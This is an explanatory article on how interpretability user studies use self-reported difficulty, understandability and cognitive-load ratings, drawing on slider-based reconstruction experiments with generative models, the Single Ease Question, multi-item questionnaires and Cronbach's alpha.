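# Self-reported understandability and cognitive load as measures of model interpretability in user studies

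## What is being measured, and why people are asked

An interpretability user study is an experiment in which people work with a machine-learning model, or with an explanation of one, and researchers try to find out how well those people come to understand it. Researchers watch what participants do, and commonly also ask them how hard or frustrating the work was, whether the model made sense, and what they would call the parts of it they handled. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a study in which 128 people looked at visualizations meant to explain an AI system, with and without an added explanation written by a language model. Its two outcomes were participants' ratings of how well they felt they understood what they saw and how far they felt they could trust it. Ratings of understanding were about 0.35 points higher with the added explanation. This difference doesn't establish that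 anyone understood more, and much of the difficulty with this kind of evidence is deciding what can be concluded from it.

### A picture generator with five sliders

A generative model turns a short list of numbers into something larger, such as an image or a curve. For example, a model might use five numbers to draw a single small shape on a plain background. Each number is a dimension of the model's internal representation. An easy way to let a person explore this representation is to attach a slider to each dimension and redraw the picture as the sliders move.

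In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested three generators of this kind with people. They built one so that its sliders matched the five properties that vary in the pictures: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A participant in their pilot study named all five on the first problem. The second generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns its own five numbers by compressing and redrawing pictures, and is trained partly to keep those numbers orderly. The same participant found that one slider changed size and two others each moved the shape diagonally, so both were needed to move it straight to the right. The third was a plain autoencoder, which is not trained to keep its numbers orderly, and the participant could not tell what its sliders did.

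A representation is disentangled when each dimension controls a separate factor of the data, and entangled when several factors share a dimension or one factor is spread across several dimensions.

These were small models even in 2021, but the same question comes up with larger ones. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reworks the representation of a model that handles both images and text, matches individual dimensions of the result with concepts such as "printer" and "grandfather", and shows explanations made from such concepts to groups of 21 to 23 people.

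### Interpretability is a claim about people

Interpretability is how well people can understand a model, or a part of it, for a stated purpose, so whether the five-slider generator is interpretable depends on its users and their purpose as well as on the software. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) ties interpretability to a given person's capacity to understand how a model reaches its decisions, and accepts that this makes the notion subjective and hard to quantify. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that a model is interpretable only for a particular audience, such as engineers or the people its decisions affect, and that researchers have to measure interpretability against that audience's goals. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) also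 requires that users be able to work effectively with the machine's output.

The diagonal sliders show why the definition should include the purpose. They work well for someone who only wants bigger shapes, but someone who has to place a shape on a mark will need to adjust them repeatedly.

Much of the field nevertheless relies on scores computed without human participants. For representations, these are usually disentanglement measures, of which the mutual information gap is typical. A researcher takes pictures whose true factors are known (the "ground truth") and obtains the model's five numbers for each picture. For every factor, the researcher calculates how much information each dimension carries about it, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides the difference by the most information any dimension could carry about that factor. The score is the average over all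 factors. If one dimension tracks size completely and no other carries any information about it, the gap for size is 1; if the top two dimensions carry the same amount, the gap is 0. On the shape pictures, Ross and colleagues' purpose-built generator scored 1.00, the variational autoencoder 0.09 and the plain autoencoder 0.03.

That calculation needs a list of the true factors. No such list exists for handwritten digits, which Ross and colleagues also used, so they could not give a disentanglement score for any of their digit models. Most real data also lack such a list. For recommendation systems, *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) had to use stand-in factors derived from item descriptions and records of what users did. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) does list a few measures that work without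 known factors.

Even with a full list of factors, a disentanglement score would not take the user into account. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) surveyed these measures in *Measuring Disentanglement* and complained that little is known about what they truly measure. In Ross and colleagues' results, a second disentanglement score was 0.40 for both their variational autoencoder for shapes and another that drew curves, yet people rated the shapes model above 6 on a seven-point scale of difficulty and the curves model at about 4. The comparison is loose because the pictures differ as well as the models. Ross and colleagues suggest that the confusing diagonal sliders may account for the difference, and a score for the amount of mixing would not show how badly a particular mixture confuses people.

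In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a different computed property under tighter control. They varied the correctness of explanations, meaning how closely an explanation points to whatever drives a model's decision, across four levels. They then had 200 people predict a simulated classifier's decisions on new cases, a task known as forward simulation. Participants with fully correct explanations got 69 percent right on average, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy was 54 percent at 70 percent correctness and about 53 percent at 55 percent correctness, so the drop in correctness between those two levels made no meaningful difference to people's predictions.

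Researchers can check a computed score against human judgement, as *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) does for its measures of how clear and how mixed a model's concepts are, but this still requires human participants. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which proposed a disentanglement measure, called human inspection too time-consuming and too subjective, but conceded that it was the only workable option for data without known factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) still describes extensive human effort to work out what each dimension does, and the automatic procedure it offers instead needs a labelled dataset.

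### What participants report, and what they do

A self-report is anything participants say about their own experience or understanding, in ratings or in words. Ross and colleagues collected five kinds of self-report in their study of models that generate pictures of digits. Participants moved sliders until the model's picture matched a target, a task called "interactive reconstruction".

- Difficulty: after a batch of problems, participants rated how hard it had been from 1 to 7, with 7 the hardest. They used the same question for the shape generators, where the plain autoencoder averaged 6.9 and the purpose-built model 4.2.
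- Frustration, again a rating. It went up when people had ten sliders to deal with and not five.
- Understandability: participants marked, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with the statement "I understood what many of the dimensions meant."
- Labels, which participants typed next to the sliders. One slider drew "rotate", "Rotation" and "LR Skew" from different people.
- Spoken comments, such as one participant's remark that the plain autoencoder's dials "didn't have any discernible meaning".

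Ratings of difficulty and frustration relate to cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory. Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, attribute this demand to the number of elements a person has to hold in mind and the connections among them. On that account, two sliders that jointly control position should take more effort than two that each have a separate function.

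Label coverage is the share of participants who gave a dimension any label, and label agreement is how closely participants' independent labels for it match in meaning. The spoken comments come from a think-aloud procedure, in which participants say what they are thinking while they work.

Performance measures record what an observer can see participants do. The share of problems solved is the simplest. With the shape generators, people solved 15 percent of the problems on the plain autoencoder and 75 percent on the purpose-built model. Forward simulation gives another, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) turns it into a measure of what an explanation is worth:

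gain = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The gain is calculated from how accurately people predict a model's outputs, not from how they felt. If they predict 70 percent correctly with the explanation and 55 percent without it, the gain is 0.15.

### Consistent and wrong

Perceived understanding is how well participants say they understand a model. Demonstrated understanding is the understanding they show by succeeding at a task that requires it. The two require different questions, as examples from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) show. One study asked participants whether they agreed that the explanations were easily understandable. Another asked participants to name the three factors that most influenced a cancer diagnosis, which researchers can mark right or wrong.

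Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, apply the same distinction to ordinary conversation. A nod or a satisfied answer in a survey is a claim to have understood. Carrying out the action demonstrates understanding, as does asking a follow-up question that would occur only to someone who had understood. Buschmeier and colleagues expect claimed and actual understanding to differ more often for knowing *that* something is so than for knowing *how* to do it, presumably because a person who tries to do something and fails finds out at once. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found such a gap, with people equally satisfied with empty explanations and useful ones.

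Asking people to demonstrate their understanding has weaknesses too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) points out that multiple-choice tests can overstate how much people understand, because participants may guess the answer or recognise one they could not have produced themselves.

A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when researchers repeat it with other raters, items or occasions, and valid if it captures what they take it to measure. Suppose ten people explore a picture generator in which the researcher has locked the shape to a circle. Rotating a circle doesn't change how it looks, so all ten conclude that the rotation slider does nothing. They rate how well they understood the sliders as 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and give the same ratings a week later. The researcher then swaps the circle for a tilted square and asks them to straighten it. Nine of the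 ten never touch the rotation slider, which suggests that their ratings were reliable but not a valid measure of understanding.

The ratings in this example may be a valid measure of perceived understanding, since all ten participants felt that they understood. They fail as a measure of demonstrated understanding, and neither repeating the question nor adding more participants who see only circles would reveal this.

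It is hard to say how often this happens with real questionnaires, because researchers often write their own items. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of work on trust in AI, argues that these items have not been validated and that results from different ones are hard to compare. Even the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a popular questionnaire in this field, lacks a proper psychometric validation, according to Baer and colleagues.

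### Why ask at all

The most obvious reason to ask people whether they understand a model is that asking takes less work than testing them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, did both. Its self-report used two statements from earlier work, including "I can predict how the model will behave." Its test had six questions with right answers, including new scenarios for which participants had to pick the system's recommendation. Researchers have to write, check and score such questions, then repeat the work for each new system.

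A second reason to ask people is that there may be no correct answer to score them against. If a model has learned its own dimensions from handwritten digits, nobody can say for certain what slider 4 means, so nobody can mark a participant's account of it right or wrong. What participants call the slider, and whether they feel they understand it, may be the most direct evidence available. This reason applies only to the meaning of a dimension. The model's output is known, so researchers can always ask people to predict or reproduce it.

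The remaining reason is the principle, held by some researchers, that the user's experience is part of interpretability. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for testing explanations on people, argues that the essence of users' understanding can be captured only by exploring how they perceive it, including how easily they understood, how confident they are in that understanding, and how confident they would be in predicting what the model will do. Shymanski and colleagues criticize satisfaction ratings but accept that the ratings are a very direct measure if the goal of an explanation is to satisfy its user.

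How much weight self-reported ratings deserve depends on the purpose. An auditor who feels at ease with a model but misses its errors has not understood it well enough to audit it, however she rates it. For someone who must work with the model every day, effort and frustration matter in themselves, and if people perform equally well with two models, the less tiring one is better. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) recommends collecting both ratings and behaviour, because researchers cannot safely infer how people will perform from how they rate. That seems right, but researchers still have to decide what the ratings add.

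Suppose ten people have worked with models A and B, and eight of them say they understood A better. The researcher can conclude that A left a better impression on those eight people, after that task and in answer to that question. Researchers usually want to make the broader claim that A is easier to understand, including for people outside the study, in a way that would show in what they could do with it.

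## Choosing a task that makes people engage with the model

Ratings of difficulty or understanding depend on what participants did before giving them. In their online experiments, Ross and colleagues had people rate three models that draw curves. One group, which had moved sliders to copy a target curve, rated the most entangled model the hardest, at 5.87 on a seven-point scale. Another group, which had studied example curves and guessed the setting of a single slider, rated the same model the easiest, at 4.47. Both groups answered the same question about the same models, so the different tasks are the most likely reason their ratings disagreed.

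### The models people worked with

The curves come from Sinelines, a dataset that Ross and colleagues made for the study. Each curve has 64 points and mixes a straight line with a wave:

height at time t = slope × t + intercept + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase)

The shapes described earlier come from dSprites, a public collection of small black-and-white pictures. Both datasets have five true factors, and every model of them had five dimensions.

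The researchers trained the variational autoencoder with a penalty that keeps its numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The purpose-built model of the shapes, which they call the "ground-truth" model, is a network trained to draw the picture from the five true values. The purpose-built model of the curves is the formula above, with a slider for each of its five quantities.

Ross and colleagues assume that these purpose-built models are more interpretable than the plain autoencoders, and they judge a task by whether its results show that difference. This seems reasonable, although a slider can match a true factor exactly and still be hard to understand from pictures, which turned out to matter for the curves.

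The handwritten digits, from the standard MNIST collection, have no known factors and so no such yardstick. Here the researchers compared the two autoencoders with three more elaborate models. One of them, the β-TCVAE, adds a second penalty in training:

loss = variational autoencoder loss + (β − 1) × total correlation

Total correlation measures how far the dimensions are from being statistically independent. The study set β to 10. A semi-supervised version of this model also received the correct digit for each picture during training. In this version, users choose the digit with unlabelled buttons and adjust the writing style with sliders. InfoGAN, a generator trained by a different method, learns similar buttons without being given the correct digits, but its buttons match the digits imperfectly.

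### Interactive reconstruction, step by step

1. The program picks two sets of dimension values from data held back from training. The model turns one set into the starting picture and the other into the target.
2. The participant sees both pictures, a control for every dimension, and a percentage that shows how closely the pictures agree.
3. Moving a control redraws the picture and updates the percentage immediately.
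4. The problem ends when agreement reaches a threshold: 90 percent for shapes and curves, 75 percent for digits.
5. Anyone who has worked on a problem for 30 seconds without solving it may skip it (45 seconds for digits). The clock stops when the participant is idle for more than three seconds.

Agreement needs a definition for each kind of data. Most of a dSprites picture is black background, so a simple count of matching pixels would be high for almost any pair. Ross and colleagues instead divided the difference between the pictures by the total brightness in both:

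disagreement = Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Σ(|xᵢ| + |x′ᵢ|)

Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the brightness of the same pixel in the two pictures. Two equal white shapes that overlap by half have a disagreement of 0.5. For the curves, disagreement is the share of the 64 points that lie more than 0.5 apart. The researchers chose the threshold for digits by asking trial users to match pictures and say when they were "far away" or "close enough".

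The program collected the difficulty ratings and logged nearly every movement, so the researchers could calculate the share of problems solved, the time taken, how far people moved the sliders, and how much error built up.

The reconstruction task is based partly on cognitive load theory, which holds that people find interacting parts harder to understand when they are explained separately. It also responds to a concern that participants in earlier experiments could ignore the explanation and guess, because the explanation and the questions were in separate parts of the screen. In reconstruction, participants answer using the same sliders that explain the model.

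### Guessing one hidden value

In the comparison task, participants see a picture and say whether a single dimension, which the study called a "dial", is low, medium or high. Low means between the 1st and 5th percentiles of the data, medium between the 48th and 52nd, and high between the 95th and 99th.

Another part of the screen shows pictures from the model. The exemplar version has three bins, for low, medium and high values, with eight examples in each. The traversal version has five rows, each with a different starting picture and seven steps from low to high. A button brings up more examples. Participants answer two questions on each dimension, ten for a five-dimension model, and learn the correct answer after each one. They rate their agreement with "I'm confident I'm right" and "The dial makes sense" from 1 to 5, and the difficulty from 1 to 7.

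Ross and colleagues designed this task to violate the principles behind their own task. It separates the dimensions, never presents the whole model, keeps the examples apart from the question, and gives feedback only after an answer. It resembles the tests that researchers already used for classification models, so it fairly represents common practice. But the two tasks differ in all of these features at once, so we can't tell from comparing them which features made the difference.

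The study had four parts:

| Study | Participants | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, shapes and curves | 3 students, thinking aloud | Two of the six combinations of task and dataset |
| Online, shapes and curves | 90 people, 15 per combination | One combination, with all three models in random order |
| Think-aloud, digits | 10 students | Reconstruction with three models in random order, with either 5 or 10 continuous dimensions |
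| Online, digits | 105 people, 15 per model | Reconstruction with one of seven models |

The six combinations come from two datasets and three tasks, counting the exemplar and traversal versions separately.

### The same models after different tasks

These are the average results from Ross and colleagues' online study of shapes and curves. The exemplar version represents the single-dimension task. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

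| Data and task | Measure | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Purpose-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | Difficulty (1–7) | 6.93 | 6.20 | 4.20 |
| | Share solved | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Shapes, single dimension | Difficulty (1–7) | 5.33 | 4.27 | 4.00 |
| | Share correct | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| | "The dial makes sense" (1–5) | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.80 |
| Curves, reconstruction | Difficulty (1–7) | 5.87 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
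| | Share solved | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Curves, single dimension | Difficulty (1–7) | 4.47 | 5.20 | 5.33 |
| | Share correct | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| | "The dial makes sense" (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.73 |

Reconstruction separates the models in the expected order on both datasets, but agreement with "The dial makes sense" barely differs between them. For the shapes, people agreed with it about as much for the plain autoencoder, whose sliders the pilot participant could not work out, as for a model purpose-built with one slider for each property. Their confidence was also similar, at 3.99 and 3.95 respectively. Someone who has just matched a picture to a bin of similar pictures may well feel that the dial makes sense, regardless of what it does.

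The online participants who did reconstruction never saw this statement, so nobody knows whether their answers to it would have differed between the models. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that it fails as a question. Only the difficulty question was asked both times, and different people answered it each time.

Across these five comparisons, people rated the models they did better on as easier, with one exception where the success rates were 0.76 and 0.75. In the traversal version on the shapes, for example, people did best with the variational autoencoder (0.73 correct) and found it easiest (3.60), while the purpose-built model had 0.60 correct and a difficulty rating of 4.47.

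Participants seem to have based their difficulty ratings on how much they struggled as well as on whether they succeeded. On the shapes, people solved more than three times as many problems with the variational autoencoder as with the plain autoencoder, yet rated it nearly as hard. The error that accumulated while they worked was about the same for both, and less than half as large for the purpose-built model. On the curves, the variational autoencoder came close to the purpose-built model in accumulated error and rated difficulty, although people solved fewer problems with it.

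With the digits, difficulty and the share solved were 5.60 and 0.38 for the plain autoencoder, 5.87 and 0.40 for the variational one, 5.67 and 0.51 for InfoGAN, 5.00 and 0.62 for the β-TCVAE, and 3.40 and 0.73 for the semi-supervised model. Disentanglement researchers would have expected broadly this order. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) includes interactive reconstruction among its methods and reports the advice to combine it with other evaluations, especially on real-world data.

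### Why the entangled curves were easy to match

In the single-dimension task on the curves, people answered 81 percent of questions correctly with the plain autoencoder and 65 percent with the purpose-built model. The difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, but Ross and colleagues found specific reasons for it in the pictures.

The plain autoencoder's "low" examples looked similar to each other, as did its "high" examples, so a participant could match the test curve to the closest bin without knowing what the dimension controlled. The pilot participants described doing this.

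The purpose-built model had the opposite problem. Its phase slider shifts the wave along, and a full shift of 2π brings the wave back to where it started. Low phases lie 1 to 5 percent of the way round this cycle and high phases 95 to 99 percent, so low and high curves differ by only 2 to 10 percent of a cycle and look nearly the same. A person who understood phase perfectly could still do no better than chance, and people scored roughly at chance on both phase and the rotation of shapes. They were almost always right about slope, shape and size. Other dimensions were hard to see only in some curves. For example, a change in frequency hardly shows when the wave is nearly flat.

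Even the layout of the examples affected people's answers. In the traversal version, where each row of pictures ran from left to right, people struggled with the shape's horizontal position but were almost always right about its vertical position.

A researcher can catch many of these problems before a study by checking whether someone who ignores the model can still answer and whether someone who understands it might fail. In this case, participants could answer while ignoring the entangled model and might fail despite understanding the disentangled one, so the difficulty ratings came out in the wrong order.

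### Solving problems by watching the score

Reconstruction needs the same check, because a participant can move a slider, watch the percentage, stop when it peaks and go on to the next slider without learning what the sliders mean. The think-aloud participants resorted to this when a model made no sense to them. This strategy should work best on a disentangled model, where setting one slider doesn't undo the others, so a high success rate would partly reflect how easy the model is to search.

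Ross and colleagues considered a version of this objection, that some models were easier only because they can draw fewer pictures, which leaves less to search through. If so, the β-TCVAE should have beaten the semi-supervised model, since it reproduces digits less accurately, but it did worse. People also improved most consistently over successive problems with the purpose-built and semi-supervised models, which looks like learning. With the shapes, blind searching is difficult at first because, by the formula above, disagreement stays at 1 until the two shapes overlap, so the participant has to look at the picture. These points make it unlikely that people were only searching, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from understanding.

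Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) removed the live score for this reason in *GANSlider*. They used the reconstruction task to study sliders and kept the model fixed. In their online study, 138 people adjusted faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2 to match target faces. There was no threshold, so participants decided when to click "done" or "skip".

This makes success partly self-reported. Dang and colleagues therefore used a face recognition model to measure the final distance to the target, without showing participants that distance. Skipped problems ended much further from the target than those marked as done. Participants learned to use the sliders better than they learned what the sliders meant. The researchers call this "interaction knowledge", meaning that people can operate a system effectively without necessarily being able to explain it.

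In a pilot reported in *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 students reconstructed pictures of wild animals with no live score, and participants asked for a similarity percentage. But a score can also cause problems. Most of the think-aloud participants working on digits complained at some point that the percentage didn't match how alike the pictures looked. Irritation with the score can easily affect ratings that the researcher wants to attribute to the model.

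Hiding the score from participants while still recording it seems better when the aim is to measure understanding. This makes it harder for participants to solve a problem blindly, and the researcher still has an objective measure. However, participants differ in how close to the goal they consider good enough, so the share marked "done" shouldn't be the only measure.

### One dimension or all of them

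A slider's effect can depend on where the other sliders are. Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, give an example with generated faces. In one face, moving along a direction that stands for youth changed little except age. In a second it also changed the smile, and in a third it removed the eyeglasses. Someone who saw only the first face would have confidently called the direction "age". Jeong and colleagues address this by following one direction from many starting faces and automatically scoring each face for attributes such as smiling. Reconstruction addresses it less directly, by giving people a new starting picture for every problem.

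Showing all dimensions together becomes a burden as their number grows. Dang and colleagues gave every participant problems with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 sliders. After each problem, participants rated how interpretable the individual sliders were, how confident they felt, and how easily they could decide which slider to move and how far. Each added slider multiplied the odds of a higher interpretability rating by 0.66, so going from one slider to five would multiply them by 0.66⁴, or about 0.19.

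The generator was the same throughout, so the "interpretability" rating fell because the task had more controls. But part of the fall may reflect a real difference in interpretability. The sliders appeared in descending order of how much variation in the faces they accounted for, so each added slider had a weaker effect, which may be harder to recognise.

Dang and colleagues recommend at most three to five sliders for consumer products. Research models often have far more dimensions, so Ross and colleagues suggest letting people label or group the sliders, or giving them problems that involve only a few sliders at a time. In either case, researchers can compare the ratings of two models only if both have the same number of visible sliders.

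### One model per person, or several

Participants who work with several models can judge each against the others. Comparing one person's ratings with each other also cancels out differences between generous and harsh raters, which is valuable in a study of ten people. But the first model affects how people approach and rate the second, so Ross and colleagues randomized the order. Randomizing spreads this effect across the models but doesn't remove it from any one person's answers.

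In the online digits study, each person saw only one model, so no one could compare the difficulty of two versions. People with ten sliders on the plain autoencoder rated it 5.27, slightly easier than the 5.60 from people with five sliders, although they solved slightly fewer problems. Each rating comes from only fifteen people, so the difference could easily be chance.

The results of Dang and colleagues show that people can respond differently when they have an opportunity to compare designs. All participants used both plain sliders and sliders with a strip of preview pictures. Their ratings after each problem did not differ significantly between the two designs. At the end, 51 people chose to comment on how interpretable the designs were, and 37 percent of them stated a preference for the previews, against 8 percent for the plain sliders. Those who commented may not be typical, but the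 final question also differed from the earlier ones by inviting a comparison.

Dang and colleagues increased the number of sliders in a fixed order, so that any practice would help with the hardest problems. Practice therefore can't explain the rise in rated difficulty, but tiredness could also have raised the ratings, and a fixed order can't separate its effect from that of the extra sliders.

Ratings can also depend on which part of the task people are thinking of. In the study by Li and colleagues, each student used two interfaces in random order. One offered groups of similar pictures to start from, and the other was based on the preview sliders. Participants generally found the groups more approachable at the start and the sliders more intuitive for fine adjustments. A single rating at the end would have hidden this difference, and a task that started close to the target would probably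 have favoured the sliders.

### Practice before the first rating

Unless participants practise first, their early ratings will partly measure how well they understood the instructions. Ross and colleagues had participants practise on a simple set of circles that varied only in size and colour, and in the reconstruction task participants had to solve the practice problems before they could go on. Li and colleagues spent 30 minutes of an average 55-minute session on training, and used cats or dogs in the training so that participants first saw the wild animals in the actual problems.

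Practice has to include every control people will need. The circles had only sliders, while two of the digit models also had buttons for choosing the digit. Ross and colleagues noticed that several online participants never used the buttons, apparently because they didn't realise they could. This was one reason they excluded anyone who solved no problems from the results. Someone who missed the buttons had to turn one digit into another with sliders meant for thickness and slant, so their difficulty rating would describe the model without its most understandable control.

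## Writing and timing the questions on difficulty and understanding

A person can find a task easy without understanding the model behind it. Suppose a participant does the single-dimension task with the plain autoencoder for curves, matches every test curve to the nearest bin and learns that most of her answers are right. She might rate the difficulty 2 out of 7 and agree strongly with "I'm confident I'm right". But she might disagree strongly with "I understood what many of the dimensions meant", because she never had to think about them. One of Ross and colleagues' pilot participants began this task by forming hypotheses about the dimensions, but found them "irrelevant" to choosing an answer.

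Conversely, someone can know what every slider does and still struggle to bring two pictures to 90 percent agreement. The pilot participant immediately named the sliders of the purpose-built shapes model, yet online participants rated its difficulty 4.2 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

Asking people about an explanation can produce a different answer again. In Shymanski and colleagues' study, people chose the age at which someone should start drawing a US Social Security pension. After each choice they saw the best age, and some also saw a comment. One of the empty comments was that filing at 70 would bring the person the most benefits in the long run. A reader could be satisfied with that comment and still not know what age to choose for the next person. The useful version explained that the person had a long lifespan and so should file later, to increase the monthly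 payments.

| What the rating is about | Example | What else could produce a favourable rating |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "Overall, this task was?" | Targets that people can match without understanding |
| The model | "I understood what many of the dimensions meant" | One or two obvious controls |
| The explanation | It is satisfying, complete and detailed enough | Clear writing that adds no information |
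| One's own answer | "I'm confident I'm right" | A close resemblance to an example |

Questions that sound similar can lead to different conclusions. Shymanski and colleagues had participants rate the AI agent and how much its explanations had helped them, using three statements for each. Ratings of the agent were statistically equivalent for empty and useful explanations. For perceived help, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence between the two kinds of explanation.

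### The Single Ease Question

Ross and colleagues took their difficulty rating, the Single Ease Question (SEQ), from usability testing, in which researchers watch people try out software. Participants answer it on a seven-point scale immediately after a task. *The Evolution of the Single Ease Question (SEQ)* (Sauro and Lewis, 2024) traces it to a questionnaire that Lewis and others developed at IBM in 1988. In 2006, Tedesco and Tullis compared several ways of rating ease and got the best results from a single five-point question. Sauro and Dumas (2009), in *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires*, extended that question to seven points because the reliability of a single question rises with the number of answer options but levels off at about seven.

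They also reversed the scale, so that it ran from very easy to very difficult. Ross and colleagues kept this direction, which makes 7 the hardest. In the current version 7 is the easiest, so anyone comparing studies has to check the direction and, if it differs, subtract one study's ratings from 8.

The exact form of the question seems to matter little. Sauro and Lewis report experiments from 2022 in which neither swapping the ends of the scale nor replacing "Overall this task was:" with "How easy or difficult was it to complete this task?" significantly changed average ratings. Their firm owns the SEQ trademark, so they have an interest in the result, but it is easy to believe because the changes were small and both wordings were neutral.

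Sauro and Lewis also give benchmarks. On a scale where 7 is easiest, the average rating is about 5.5, which goes with an average completion rate of 71 percent. Applying these figures to interpretability studies would be a mistake. The purpose-built shapes model's rating, converted to the same direction, was 3.8, which would count as "difficult" on Sauro and Lewis's list of adjectives. Yet people solved 75 percent of its problems, slightly more than the benchmark rate. Matching pictures with sliders is evidently harder work than the usual online task, even when people succeed. Bentley University advises using the question mainly to compare tasks within one's own system, and asking "why" after an unfavourable rating.

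The main evidence on sensitivity, meaning how readily a question detects a real difference, comes from Sauro and Dumas. They had 26 people do the same five tasks in two versions of a program for expense reports. After each attempt, participants rated the difficulty in one of three formats:

- the seven-point question;
- a long vertical scale whose nine labels run from no difficulty at all to extreme difficulty;
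- a number of their own choosing, where a task twice as hard as a simple reference task should get twice the number.

With the seven-point question, participants rated one version as significantly harder on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, neither the ratings nor the time people needed differed significantly between the versions. Sauro and Dumas drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes between 3 and 20 people and counted how often a sample showed a significant difference. The seven-point question and the labelled scale performed about equally well. The free numbers did worse in samples of more than eight, although only their overall difference from the labelled scale was statistically significant.

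This makes the SEQ a sensible choice for a small study, but it doesn't show how many people a researcher needs to tell two models apart. All the samples came from the same 26 people, who had used both versions of the program, and one version was clearly slower to use. Two models could differ much less than those two versions did.

A seven-point scale can also be too short to distinguish between very difficult models. Fifteen people gave the plain autoencoder for shapes an average difficulty of 6.93, so fourteen must have chosen 7 and one must have chosen 6. If they had then seen a worse model, only one of them could have given it a higher difficulty rating.

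### Scales with several items

A single question is enough for a narrow subject, like the difficulty of a task people have just finished. Understanding is broader, and several researchers have tried to measure it, or something close to it, by combining ratings of multiple items.

In Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from 2018, participants rate the explanation. They rate whether it is satisfying, sufficiently detailed, complete and useful for their goals. They also rate whether it helps them understand how the system works, tells them how to use it, and shows them how accurate it is.

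Shymanski and colleagues mention that Hoffman and colleagues checked nine questions with a content validity ratio. For this, experts judge whether each item is essential:

content validity ratio = (experts who call the item essential − half of all experts) / half of all experts

If eight of ten experts call an item essential, its ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6. The ratio shows whether experts consider the item relevant to satisfaction, not whether people who give high ratings have understood anything. Baer and colleagues, who consider the scale unvalidated, analysed its items individually and treated them as exploratory.

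The System Causability Scale, which Holzinger and colleagues published in 2020, is also about explanations and is aimed at professionals such as doctors. Its ten items are modelled on a general usability questionnaire. Some concern understanding, such as whether people understood the explanations in the context of their work, could do so without support, and felt that the explanations helped them understand causes. Others cover how the explanations were delivered, such as whether people could change the level of detail and whether the explanations arrived promptly. The score is the sum of the ratings divided by the maximum possible sum, so a fast system with adjustable explanations could outscore a slower one that people understood better. Holzinger and colleagues introduced the scale with an illustrative medical example, which is not enough to establish what the total measures.

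Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire is about the system, and its subscale for understanding and predictability has four items. Participants rate whether the system's state was always clear, whether they could understand why things happened, whether the system reacted unpredictably, and whether it was difficult to tell what it would do next. Researchers reverse the last two ratings before averaging all four.

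Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, used this questionnaire and two items of their own. Their 213 participants adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI system's recommendations. They cooked three eggs without an explanation of the recommendations, then three with one. Agreement with "I was able to understand the AI recommendations for cooking the egg" rose from 3.38 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, and agreement with the item on understanding how the machine works rose from 3.12 to 3.70. The average on Körber's subscale was 3.3 both times.

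The same people answered all these questions at the same points in the study, so the content of the items probably explains the difference. The explanations specified which settings to adjust and within what range, which could easily make the recommendations feel clearer without making the system seem more predictable. The study would have found a clear gain in understanding if it had used only the two new items, but no gain if it had used only the subscale. Practice may also account for part of the rise, since everyone cooked the eggs without explanations first.

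For a study of sliders, none of these scales is a good substitute for direct questions. A participant with five sliders and no written explanation can't sensibly rate whether "the explanation" was complete. Researchers who adapt the items should treat the result as a new questionnaire, because the evidence for the original wording may not apply to it.

### Why consistent answers are not enough

Researchers who combine several items usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to the items vary together. For a scale with k items, it is:

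α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If answers to the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1.

Suppose four people rate three statements about a model from 1 to 5:

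| Participant | "I understood the sliders" | "The sliders made sense" | "I knew what the sliders did" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each item has a variance of 2.5, so the three variances add up to 7.5. The variance of the totals is 21.5. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 7.5/21.5), or about 0.98, which is very high.

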